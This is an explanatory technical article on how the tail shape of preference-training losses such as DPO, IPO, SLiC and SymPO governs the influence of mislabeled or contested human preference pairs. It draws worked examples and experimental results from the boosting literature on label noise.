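# How the tail of a loss function decides what noisy human preference labels do to a model

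## What is the tail of a loss, and how does it weight a preference pair?

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, and marks the response that seems better. The two responses and the mark make up a *preference pair*. Training on many thousands of pairs moves the model towards the kind of response that annotators choose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons for training this way: nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a response, and people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

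Annotators sometimes mark the wrong response or disagree with each other. The damage a bad label does depends partly on the *loss function*, the rule that gives each pair a penalty that training tries to lower. When the model strongly favors the response that the label rejects, some losses give the pair enormous weight and others give it almost none. This difference comes from the tail of the loss, which is its shape far from zero.

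Developers still use such labels in 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data for reinforcement learning. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) puts human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Some labels come from models instead of people. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of over 100,000 pairs in which people annotated the pairs for instruction following and a reward model scored the responses for writing tasks. Lambert says outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI labels for the latest models.

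### From a preference to a margin

The older way to use the pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Then they train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Fitting a reward model takes some assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference in their rewards:

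P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Developers then fit the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs.

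*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it in a few steps. They began with the second stage of RLHF, where the language model π should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. A parameter β sets the price of moving. The best solution has a known form:

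π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, so computing it is infeasible in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a difference between two quantities that the language model itself supplies, and Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the same logistic loss that reward models use. The method is now widely used. *Jais 2* (2026) reports using it for a family of Arabic-centered models and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that used it.

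Both methods therefore reduce a pair to one number, the *margin* z, which is the model's score for the response labeled better minus its score for the other response. The score is the reward for a reward model, and β times the logarithm of π/π_ref for DPO. The margin is positive when the model agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. Reversing the label changes only the sign of z.

With DPO, small changes per token can produce a large margin, because log-probabilities add up over the tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). *Index SLM* sets β to 0.1, so a margin of −5 corresponds to a gap of 50 between the two log-probability ratios. In a response of 500 tokens, a shift of 0.1 per token is enough to produce that gap, which makes each token of the chosen response about 10% less likely than it was under the reference model.

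A preference loss can use functions of the margin other than the logistic loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that fitting a reward model is a binary classification problem, in which the model predicts which of two responses the annotator chose. Statisticians have studied losses for such problems for decades, and any of them becomes a preference loss when the pair's margin replaces the classifier's margin. Among existing methods, DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss of support vector machines, and IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the squared loss. Tang and colleagues also listed the exponential and Savage losses, which no preference method used at the time.

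They proved that the correspondence holds at the optimum too. Minimizing one of these losses directly gives the same language model as fitting a reward model with that loss and then carrying out the second stage of RLHF perfectly. So an argument about the shape of the loss applies to both routes, at least where it concerns the final optimum. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the same view of reward modeling in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* and used it to bring in losses such as the sigmoid loss, in a method they named SymPO.

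### The pull of a pair

Write φ(z) for the penalty on a pair with margin z. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the average penalty. By the chain rule, the step that one pair contributes is proportional to

−φ′(z) · ∇z

The first factor is a single number, minus the slope of the loss at z, which we call the *pull* of the pair, or its gradient weight. The second factor, ∇z, is the direction in parameter space that raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A pair with zero pull has no effect on the step, and a pair with negative pull moves the model away from the label. How far a pair moves the model also depends on the size of ∇z, which varies from pair to pair, but the pull is the part that the choice of loss controls.

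For DPO the pull is σ(−z), which is close to 1 when the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label and close to 0 when it strongly agrees. Rafailov and colleagues annotate this factor in their formula as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which assumes that the label is correct. If the annotator clicked on the wrong response and the model ranks the two correctly, the weight is high because the reward estimate is *right*. The loss depends only on the margin, which is the same in both cases, so both get the same weight.

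Here are the six losses, in the form that uses z directly:

| Loss | φ(z) | Pull, −φ′(z) | Pull in the left tail (z very negative) | Pull in the right tail (z very positive) | Preference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e⁻ᶻ | e⁻ᶻ | grows exponentially | fades to 0 | – |
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | σ(−z) | levels off at 1 | fades to 0 | DPO, Bradley-Terry reward models |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 below z = 1, then 0 | stays at 1 | exactly 0 | SLiC |
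| Squared | (z − 1)² | 2(1 − z) | grows in proportion to the distance | negative, and growing | IPO |
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | σ(z)σ(−z) | fades to 0 | fades to 0 | SymPO |
| Savage | σ(−z)² | 2σ(z)σ(−z)² | fades to 0 | fades to 0, faster than the sigmoid | – |

Evaluating the third column at four margins gives the pull at each one. The last column is the pull at −5 divided by the pull at 0, where the model scores both responses equally.

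| Loss | z = −5 | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 3 | Pull at −5 ÷ pull at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 148 | 20.1 | 1 | 0.050 | 148 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 2.0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared | 12 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Savage | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.053 |

The raw numbers are not quite comparable between rows, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies every pull by ten, and a learning rate one tenth as large undoes it. Such rescaling doesn't change the ratio between pulls within a row. Under the exponential loss (the loss behind the boosting algorithm AdaBoost), one pair at z = −5 pulls as hard as about 3,000 pairs at z = 3, where the model already agrees with the labels. Under the logistic loss, it pulls as hard as 21 of them. Under the sigmoid loss, it would take seven pairs at −5 to match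 one at 3.

The sigmoid loss gives the most weight to pairs at z = 0, where the model is undecided, while the Savage loss peaks at z = −0.69, where the model leans slightly against the label. Both losses give little weight to pairs whose labels the model firmly contradicts.

A bounded pull is a weaker property than a bounded loss. The logistic loss rises without limit as z falls, roughly along a straight line, but its pull never exceeds 1. The sigmoid and Savage losses never exceed 1, so as z falls their curves must flatten and their pull must shrink toward zero.

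The slope of a loss also depends on which variable it is measured against. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025), a paper on classification, warns that the gradient of losses like cross-entropy becomes infinite as the predicted probability of the label approaches zero. Cross-entropy with two classes is the logistic loss, whose pull levels off at 1. Both statements are true because the paper takes the slope with respect to the probability p = σ(z), while the pull is the size of the slope with respect to the margin z. The slope of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, so at z = −5, where p is 0.0067, it has size 149. But a small change in z there changes p by only 0.0066 times as much. Multiplying the two gives 0.99, the pull in the table, and this product reaches the model's parameters. Measured against the margin, then, the logistic loss is much gentler in the left tail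 than the exponential loss, though considerably harsher than a loss whose pull fades.

### Left tail and right tail

Papers on these losses use "tail" for either end of the curve, often without specifying which. The *left tail* is the loss at large negative margins, where the model strongly disagrees with the label, and the *right tail* is the loss at large positive margins, where it strongly agrees.

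Tang and colleagues focus on the right tail, which determines whether training stops once the model agrees with a label. With the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the pull shrinks but stays positive, so the margin keeps growing. With the hinge loss, the pull stops at z = 1, and the squared loss pushes the margin back down if it goes further. They illustrate this with three possible responses and three consistent labels, in which the first response beats the second and third, and the second beats the third. DPO keeps raising the probability of the first response towards certainty, despite the term meant to keep the model near its reference. The squared and hinge losses limit this increase.

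This grouping makes sense for the right tail but is badly misleading for the left, because it puts the exponential and Savage losses together even though their pulls at z = −5 differ by a factor of more than 11,000. (Tang and colleagues also wrongly count the Savage loss as convex. A convex curve that falls from left to right cannot flatten out on the left, as the Savage loss does.) *Variation-Bounded Loss* deals with the left tail instead. It argues that examples with wrong labels often have low confidence, so a loss that is very steep at low confidence will fit some of the wrong labels.

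Which tail matters for a given label depends on whether the model currently accepts or rejects that label. Suppose a model scores response A above response B by 3, and A really is better. A correct label gives z = 3 and a reversed label gives z = −3. Under the logistic loss, the correct label has weight 0.047 and the reversed one has weight 0.95, so one reversed label balances about 20 correct ones. Under the exponential loss, it balances about 400. Under the sigmoid loss, the two weights are equal, as they are for every *symmetric loss*, meaning a loss for which φ(z) + φ(−z) is constant. Differentiating this sum shows that the slopes at z and −z are equal.

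Now suppose the model has learned the wrong label and scores B above A by 3. The margin is now 3, so the left tail no longer matters. The logistic loss still strengthens the error a little, the hinge loss leaves it unchanged, and the squared loss weakens it with a pull of −4. But the squared loss only brings the margin back to 1, so the model still scores B above A, and only other pairs can reverse that order.

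A heavy left tail is useful when the model is confidently wrong. The model may score a fluent but false answer far above a clumsy true one, and a careful annotator who picks the true one creates a pair at z = −5. The model has the most to learn from this pair. The logistic loss gives it nearly full weight, while the sigmoid loss gives it 0.007. Whether a weak left tail protects the model from bad labels or keeps it from learning from good ones depends on how many labels are wrong, which can't be determined from the loss itself.

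Fading in the right tail is useful for a different reason: pairs that the model has already learned need to lose their influence at some point. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight from DPO, so that every pair had equal influence regardless of its margin, they found that the language model could degenerate.

The table may overstate how much the tails matter in practice. DPO normally starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, so the tails matter only as the model moves away from it. How far it moves depends a good deal on β. Tang and colleagues trained models on human comparisons of summaries with each of their losses, using a separate 11-billion-parameter model as the judge. The best performance was similar for all the losses, though the β that produced it was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated variant and nearer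 10 for most of the others. In a second test, with a prompted language model judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β seemed to matter more. These experiments used the labels as collected, so they are evidence that the shape of the loss makes little difference on ordinary data, but they don't show what happens when many labels are wrong.

### Mislabeled pairs and contested pairs

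A label can conflict with a good model for two different reasons, and an example from Lambert illustrates both. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. One poem begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The other begins "In circles bright" and ignores it. If a hurried annotator marks the second poem as better, the pair is *mislabeled*, meaning that it has a right answer and the dataset records the opposite. The annotator would take the label back if shown the instruction again, and nearly everyone else would agree.

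If the prompt drops the rule and asks only for a short poem about a goldfish, the same two poems can become a *contested pair*, one on which careful annotators split. Lambert thinks the second poem is weaker, but a reader who likes its looser rhythm could choose it, and rereading the poems would not show that either person had made a mistake. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* includes "Which poem is better?" among its examples of questions with no right answer. If six annotators in ten prefer the first poem and the developer asks only one, there is a 40% chance that the dataset records the minority's choice, which is still a true report of that annotator's preference.

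Annotators often answer on a scale from much better through slightly better to much worse, and some scales have an even number of steps so that nobody can declare a tie. Developers then commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training a reward model, so a hesitant choice between two good poems is stored the same way as a confident choice between a poem that follows the instruction and one that doesn't.

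Theory and experiments usually model errors with a *flip rate* ε, the probability that a label is reversed before training. This suits a hurried annotator, whose slips could fall on any pair, but it suits other errors less well. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always favors one model's responses, say GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. This annotator correctly labels every pair where GPT-4 did better and mislabels the rest. A contested pair has no correct label to reverse, so a flip rate is the wrong way to describe it.

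But a slip on the first goldfish prompt and a minority choice on the second can have the same negative margin, in which case each of the six losses gives them the same pull. A loss that fades in the left tail will discount the slip, as the developer wants, but it will discount the minority reader's taste just as much.

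## What did mislabeled examples do to AdaBoost, and did the logistic loss help?

Long before anyone trained language models on preferences, researchers studied how wrong labels affect *boosting*, a method that combines many crude classifiers into an accurate one. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced the best-known boosting algorithm, AdaBoost, in the mid-1990s. It minimizes the exponential loss, which puts no upper limit on an example's pull on the model. In 2000 Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and many statisticians expected it to handle wrong labels much better. In most experiments it did slightly better than AdaBoost, and in some it did worse.

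### How AdaBoost weights its examples

A training example has some features x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. In each round AdaBoost trains a *weak classifier*, which only has to do somewhat better than guessing. Often this is a *stump*, a rule that compares a single feature with a threshold. Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, describe the procedure in these steps:

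1. Give each of the n examples the weight 1/n.
2. Train a weak classifier g on the weighted examples, and add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. Call this total *err*.
3. Give g a vote of size α = ½ ln((1 − err)/err), so that a more accurate classifier has a larger vote.
4. Multiply the weight of each example that g got wrong by exp(α) and the weight of each other example by exp(−α). Rescale the weights so that they add up to one, and go back to step 2.

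The finished classifier adds up the votes, F(x) = α₁g₁(x) + α₂g₂(x) + …, and predicts the sign of the sum.

Step 4 uses the exponential loss implicitly. For a single labeled example, the margin is z = y·F(x). Each round multiplies the example's weight by exp(−α·y·g(x)), and over all rounds these factors multiply to exp(−z). The weight is therefore the pull of the exponential loss, apart from the rescaling. Step 3 sets the size of the vote, α, using the same loss. Adding αg to F multiplies the total loss by (1 − err)·exp(−α) + err·exp(α), and the α in step 3 minimizes this factor.

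### One wrong label over seven rounds

Suppose one of 100 examples has the wrong label and every weak classifier has an err of 0.3, which gives it a vote of 0.42. After rescaling, step 4 multiplies the weight of a misclassified example by 1.67 and the weight of any other example by 0.71. Suppose also that every weak classifier predicts the true class of the mislabeled example. AdaBoost counts each of these predictions as a mistake.

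| Rounds completed | Margin of the mislabeled example | Its share of all weight | Share of an example that every classifier gets right | Logistic pull at the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 1.7% | 0.71% | 0.60 |
| 3 | −1.27 | 4.6% | 0.36% | 0.78 |
| 5 | −2.12 | 12.9% | 0.19% | 0.89 |
| 7 | −2.97 | 35.7% | 0.09% | 0.95 |

In the eighth round, the mislabeled example has more than 30% of the weight, so a weak classifier can keep its weighted error at 0.3 only by agreeing with the wrong label. If that classifier is a stump, agreeing also changes its prediction for every other example on the same side of the threshold.

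After seven rounds, the mislabeled example has a margin of about −3, and one that is always classified correctly has a margin of about 3. These are the same margins as in the earlier example, where one reversed label balanced about 400 correct ones under the exponential loss and about 20 under the logistic loss.

LogitBoost produces the logistic loss's pull indirectly. In each round it fits a regression in which an example has weight p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of its label. At a margin of −2.97 this weight is only 0.05, but the regression's target for that example has size 20, and their product is 0.95, as in the table. MadaBoost, which Carlos Domingo and Osamu Watanabe proposed in 2000, is closer to AdaBoost. It uses AdaBoost's weights but caps each one at its starting value, so its pull is flat in the left tail, like that of the hinge loss.

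### Experiments with flipped class labels

Wrong labels can distort the test as well as the training. If an experimenter flips 20% of all labels and then sets some examples aside for testing, a perfect classifier will appear to have an error of 20%. With two classes and independent flips at rate ε,

error against noisy labels = ε + (1 − 2ε) × error against clean labels

When 20% of labels are flipped, a classifier with 10% error on clean labels has a measured error of 26%, and a 10-point gap between two classifiers shrinks to 6 points.

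Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, ran AdaBoost with C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, instead of stumps. The comparisons included a single C4.5 tree and *bagging*, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote, so it doesn't give hard examples more weight. Dietterich flipped labels in nine data sets before splitting them for testing, so the test labels were noisy too. The table counts the data sets on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

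| Flip rate | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 wins, 0 losses, 3 ties | 5 wins, 0 losses, 4 ties |
| 5% | 3 wins, 3 losses, 3 ties | 1 win, 5 losses, 3 ties |
| 10% | 2 wins, 3 losses, 4 ties | 1 win, 6 losses, 2 ties |
| 20% | 3 wins, 6 losses, 0 ties | 0 wins, 6 losses, 3 ties |

Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to eliminate AdaBoost's lead. At 20%, it did worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets, though it combined up to 100 such trees. Dietterich warns that the significance test finds differences somewhat too often, but the reversal is too large for that to explain. These results don't show that the exponential loss caused the reversal, because bagging differs from AdaBoost in much more than its treatment of the left tail.

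A more direct test is to keep the boosting and change the loss, as Freund's BrownBoost (2001) does with a loss that changes during training. The user decides in advance what share of the training examples the classifier may misclassify, and this sets the total running time c. An example with margin z then has weight exp(−(z + s)²/c), where s is the time remaining. The weight peaks at z = −s, which is below zero at first, so examples gain weight as their margins fall towards it, as in AdaBoost. Later the peak moves up towards zero, and examples far below it lose nearly all their weight. If the user allows an error of 20%, c is about 0.82, and the weight at a margin of −1.5 falls from 0.57 with all the time remaining to 0.06 with none. RobustBoost (2009) adds a target margin for the examples that the algorithm has not abandoned.

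McDonald, Hand and Eckley, in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Boosting Algorithms on Real Data Sets*, compared AdaBoost, LogitBoost and BrownBoost, all with stumps. They flipped 20% of the labels and reported these test errors:

| Data set | AdaBoost, no flips | LogitBoost, no flips | AdaBoost, 20% flips | LogitBoost, 20% flips | BrownBoost, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.8% | 3.7% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 23.0% |
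| Credit | 10.5% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 28.9% |
| Wine | 4.1% | 4.6% | 28.7% | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| Balance | 18.5% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 24.7% | 28.0% |

Every algorithm's error on the breast cancer data jumped to 23% or 24%, which suggests that the test labels were noisy. If so, the errors against the correct labels were only about 5% or 6%. On the credit data they would be 19% for AdaBoost, 13.5% for LogitBoost and 15% for BrownBoost. LogitBoost led by nine points on the balance data, but it already led by six without any flips. It also ran for at most 20 rounds, while AdaBoost could run for 100 and so had more rounds in which to fit the wrong labels. BrownBoost was given the true flip rate and still had no clear advantage over LogitBoost, which surprised McDonald and colleagues.

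### Where fading weights made a large difference

Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, found a much larger effect on artificial data. They took the design from Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, who had used it in proving that random flips can mislead any booster with a convex loss. Each example has 21 features, each +1 or −1, and a simple majority of the features always gives the correct label. In a quarter of the examples all 21 features agree. In the rest the majority is 11 to 10 or, in an easier version, 13 to 8. Cheamanunkul and colleagues trained on 1,600 examples for 200 rounds and measured the error against clean labels:

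| Majority in the harder examples | Flip rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 10 | 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 11 to 10 | 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 11 to 10 | 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |
| 13 to 8 | 10% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 13 to 8 | 20% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 13 to 8 | 30% | 12% | 11% | 4% | 3% |

Without flips all four algorithms made no errors. With flips, the logistic loss gained at most two points over the exponential loss, while the fading weights gained up to 23. Measured against the noisy labels, the contrast is much weaker: at 30% flips in the harder version, AdaBoost and LogitBoost both scored 36% and BrownBoost 31%. (These figures are slightly lower than the formula for independent flips gives, for reasons that the paper doesn't explain.)

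Mislabeled examples with 21 agreeing features caused the harm. A good classifier is most confident about examples of this kind, so flipping a label makes the margin strongly negative. AdaBoost and LogitBoost stopped improving after about 50 rounds, with large weights on these mislabeled examples. BrownBoost and RobustBoost had cut those weights by round 100 and kept improving.

This protection depends on a good guess of the flip rate. When the true rate was 20%, both algorithms had a clean training error of 34% with a target error of 18%, and zero with a target of 22%. The results in the table come from a version that starts with a target of zero and raises it whenever training gets stuck.

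A fixed loss can also have this effect. *Boosting in the Presence of Outliers* (Li and Bradic, 2018) used 4σ(−z)², which is four times the Savage loss. On the Long and Servedio problem with 10% of labels flipped, its clean error was 0.02%, compared with 25.1% for AdaBoost, 22.6% for LogitBoost and 0.2% for RobustBoost.

The gains were smaller on real data. Li and Bradic also trained on sensor readings from electric motors and tested on clean labels. At the highest of their four flip rates, AdaBoost's error was 17.3%, LogitBoost's 15.0%, the Savage-type loss's 14.3% and RobustBoost's 12.8%. Cheamanunkul and colleagues used satellite images and measured the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect. With 20% flips and 1,126 training examples, AdaBoost scored 0.946, LogitBoost 0.942, BrownBoost 0.961 and RobustBoost 0.966. Ignoring hard examples, as BrownBoost and RobustBoost do, hurts when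 their labels are right. With four times the data and no flips, these two scored about 0.976, while AdaBoost and LogitBoost both scored 0.983.

Krause and Singer (2004), in *Leveraging the Margin More Carefully*, tested which flipped labels hurt most. They generated 1,000 points on the two sides of a boundary in 40 dimensions and sorted them into quarters by distance from it. Then they flipped labels at random in the farthest quarter only, in the two farthest quarters, and so on, and tested on clean labels. With the logistic loss, the error rose sharply when the farthest quarter had flipped labels, and much less as they added the other quarters. So flips did the most damage on the easiest examples, those farthest from the boundary, where a wrong label's pull on the model is close to its maximum.

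Their own loss includes the flip rate ε: −ln((1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)). Its gradient approaches zero in the left tail. With one training algorithm, the error stayed very low until flips reached the quarter of examples nearest the boundary. With a second algorithm, which used the same loss up to scaling, the error rose steadily as each quarter was added, so the shape of the loss was evidently only part of the explanation.

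### Does the loss explain what boosting does?

Mease and Wyner questioned whether the loss explains AdaBoost's behavior at all. They argued against the "statistical view" of Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, which treats boosting as minimizing a loss step by step. In a textbook, the same three statisticians called the logistic version "far more robust in noisy settings".

In Mease and Wyner's first simulation, though, LogitBoost did worse than AdaBoost. They drew 200 training examples with 20 features, five of which determined the label, flipped labels at a rate of 10%, and boosted trees with eight leaves. After 1,000 rounds, LogitBoost's error was 3.1 points higher on average, and it was higher in 96 of 100 repetitions. In a second design, the gap was 6.9 points, and LogitBoost's error was higher in all 100 repetitions. Both comparisons used noisy test labels, so the gaps measured against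 clean labels were somewhat larger.

Another of their simulations shows that a classifier can fit wrong labels with little loss of accuracy. The features carried no information, and each label had a 20% chance of being +1, so the best rule was to predict −1 everywhere. AdaBoost with 256-leaf trees fitted all 5,000 training labels, including every +1, yet its error on new examples was 20.0%, the lowest possible. The trees had isolated each +1 in a region so small that new examples almost never fell into it. A stump can't do this, because its one threshold divides all the data. The harm from a heavy left tail therefore depends on how much a single training example affects the model's predictions for other examples. Dietterich's results with C4.5 show, however, that large trees don't always prevent this harm.

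The journal published six replies with the paper. Kristin Bennett repeated the second comparison and traced LogitBoost's decline to its step size. After about 375 rounds, the training loss was tiny and LogitBoost's fixed-size steps were too large to lower it further. Test error rose from then on. Bennett saw no evidence of overfitting when both algorithms stopped at the same small training loss. Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu noted that stopping LogitBoost at around 400 rounds cut the gap to less than a point. Mease and Wyner answered that the right stopping time is hard to estimate in practice and that AdaBoost didn't need one.

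By Bennett's explanation, the logistic loss was not at fault in this experiment, but the explanation also supports the wider point that the procedure matters as well as the loss. Freund and Schapire made a similar argument in their reply. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying F by a large constant drives the exponential loss towards zero without changing any predictions, so a low loss is weak evidence that the classifier will do well on new data. Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle cited an even stranger result from Wyner, who found that doubling the size of AdaBoost's steps stops the exponential loss from ever decreasing, yet the classifier did about as well on average.

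Others thought the simulations were unrepresentative. Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov gave an example with two features in which AdaBoost began to overfit after a few dozen rounds, though adding eight irrelevant features stopped the overfitting. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani accepted that AdaBoost beat LogitBoost in the first simulation, but said they had since moved on to gradient boosting, which typically outperforms both.

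The dispute makes the comparison of AdaBoost with LogitBoost weak evidence about tails in either direction. The two algorithms differ in their steps as well as their losses, and experimenters often ran them for different numbers of rounds. The results on the Long and Servedio data are more convincing because several algorithms with fading weights succeeded there while both convex losses failed, although that data was built to make convex losses fail.

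### From class labels to preference pairs

In 2003 Freund, Raj Iyer, Schapire and Yoram Singer applied the exponential loss to preferences in an algorithm called RankBoost. It trains on pairs in which item a should rank above item b, such as two films that a viewer has rated. Each round adds a weak ranker h, which gives every item a number, and multiplies the weight of each pair by exp(−α(h(a) − h(b))). After all rounds the weight is proportional to e⁻ᶻ, where z, the pair's margin, is the total score of a minus that of b. If seven weak rankers place b one unit above a, each with a vote α of 0.42, the pair ends up with a margin of −2.97 and 19 times its starting weight before rescaling, just like the mislabeled example in AdaBoost.

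RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2005, trains a neural network to score items and applies the logistic loss to the difference between two items' scores. Developers now use the same loss to train Bradley-Terry reward models, with the network's score as the reward. Based on the seven-round arithmetic, a reversed pair should do less damage to RankNet than to RankBoost.

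That is a prediction from the two formulas, and the boosting experiments can't confirm its size because they flipped class labels one example at a time. Ranking data can also contain errors in the rating of a single item, which affect many pairs at once. If a viewer mistakenly gives a favorite film one star and the developer forms pairs from the ratings, the film loses to every better-rated film. That one mistake produces many reversed pairs, which all push the film's score down.

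## Can any convex loss withstand random label flips?

The artificial data on which AdaBoost and LogitBoost both failed comes from a theorem about *convex* losses. A loss is convex if its pull never shrinks as the margin falls, so the pull cannot fade in the left tail. The exponential, logistic, hinge and squared losses are all convex. Convex losses are popular because, with a linear model, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

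Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved their theorem for any loss φ that meets these conditions:

- φ is convex and never rises as z rises, and its slope changes continuously.
- The slope at z = 0 is negative, and φ(z) approaches 0 as z grows.

The exponential and logistic losses qualify. The hinge loss fails on a technicality, because it has a kink at z = 1. The squared loss does not qualify because it rises again beyond z = 1.

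For any qualifying loss and any flip rate ε strictly between 0 and ½, the theorem provides four examples that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. But when a share ε of the labels is randomly flipped, the weights with the lowest expected loss misclassify two of the four, which is no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that exactly a share ε of each example's copies has the wrong label, so the errors are not due to unlucky sampling, and more data of the same kind would not help.

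In the theorem, the data is chosen after the loss and the flip rate, so different convex losses may fail on different data. In the example below, the logistic loss sometimes succeeds where the exponential loss fails.

### The four examples

Each example has two features, and the classifier scores it as w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second, with no constant term. All four correct labels are positive, so the score is also the margin. The number γ is positive and below 1/6.

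| Example | Copies | Features | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | (1, 0) | w₁ |
| Penalizer | 2 | (γ, −γ) | γ(w₁ − w₂) |
| Puller | 1 | (γ, 5γ) | γ(w₁ + 5w₂) |

The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. The penalizers, which make up half the data, are classified correctly only if w₁ is larger than w₂.

Data sets with only positive labels are unusual in classification but natural for preferences. Suppose a reward model scores answers by correctness and detail, with weights w₁ and w₂, and let each example be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. In the large-margin pair, the chosen answer is far more correct. In the penalizer pairs, it is slightly more correct and slightly less detailed. In the puller pair, it is slightly more correct and much more detailed. The chosen answer is more correct in every pair, so a reward model that scores only correctness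 would match all the labels. There is no constant term because a constant added to every reward cancels when the rewards are subtracted.

### Solving for the best weights

With 10% flips, nine in ten copies of an example pull its margin up and one in ten pulls it down. The net pull at margin z is

n(z) = 0.9 × pull(z) − 0.1 × pull(−z)

At the minimum, the net pulls on each weight balance. Write u for the penalizers' margin and v for the puller's. The two gradient equations are then

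n(w₁) + 2γ·n(u) + γ·n(v) = 0 (for w₁)

−2γ·n(u) + 5γ·n(v) = 0 (for w₂)

The second gives 2n(u) = 5n(v), and putting that into the first gives n(w₁) = −6γ·n(v).

For the logistic loss, n(z) simplifies to 0.9 − σ(z). The penalizers cross the decision boundary at u = 0, where n(u) is 0.4. Then n(v) must be 0.16, so σ(v) = 0.74 and v = 1.046. Since w₁ = w₂ at this point, v is also 6γw₁, and the remaining equation becomes σ(w₁) = 0.9 + 0.96γ, which gives γ ≈ 0.057. For the exponential loss, n(z) = 0.9e⁻ᶻ − 0.1eᶻ, and the same steps give eᵛ = 1.8 and γ ≈ 0.074. The minimizer of each loss misclassifies the penalizers when γ is below the value for that loss.

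| γ | Exponential: (w₁, w₂) | Penalizers' margin | Logistic: (w₁, w₂) | Penalizers' margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | (1.35, 1.22) | 0.011 | (3.52, 2.06) | 0.116 |
| 0.065 | (1.31, 1.52) | −0.014 | (3.20, 2.64) | 0.037 |
| 0.05 | (1.27, 2.01) | −0.037 | (2.92, 3.54) | −0.031 |

At γ = 0.065, only the exponential loss fails. At γ = 0.05, both losses fail, and a reward model trained with either would put more weight on detail than on correctness.

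### Few expensive errors or many cheap ones

A classifier that uses only the first feature needs w₁ = 20 to give the penalizers a margin of 1 when γ is 0.05. A flipped copy of the large-margin example then has a margin of −20, so its logistic loss is about 20 and its exponential loss is about 485 million. Freund's *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) makes the same comparison for large negative margins, where the exponential loss of a flipped example is e raised to the absolute value of its margin, and the logistic loss is roughly that absolute value.

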